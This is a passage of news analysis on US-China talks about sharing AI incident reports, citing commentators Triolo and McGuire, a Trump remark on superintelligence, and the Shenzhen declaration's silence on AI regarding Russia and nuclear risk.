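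Much of the system for sharing AI incident reports still has to be built. Triolo says each government would first need to require its own companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which ones to share. McGuire told a panel that the September results might be near the most the relationship could support, because China is close enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up. Before the summit, Trump said he wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is", according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).

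Neither government has agreed to limit its AI systems, so the dialogue would not protect a third country from an AI-enabled disarming strike. Russia, the country most likely to write an AI clause, is not a member. The Shenzhen declaration promises Russia talks on nuclear risks, but the text, which the Greek news site Newsbomb published in full, does not mention AI.
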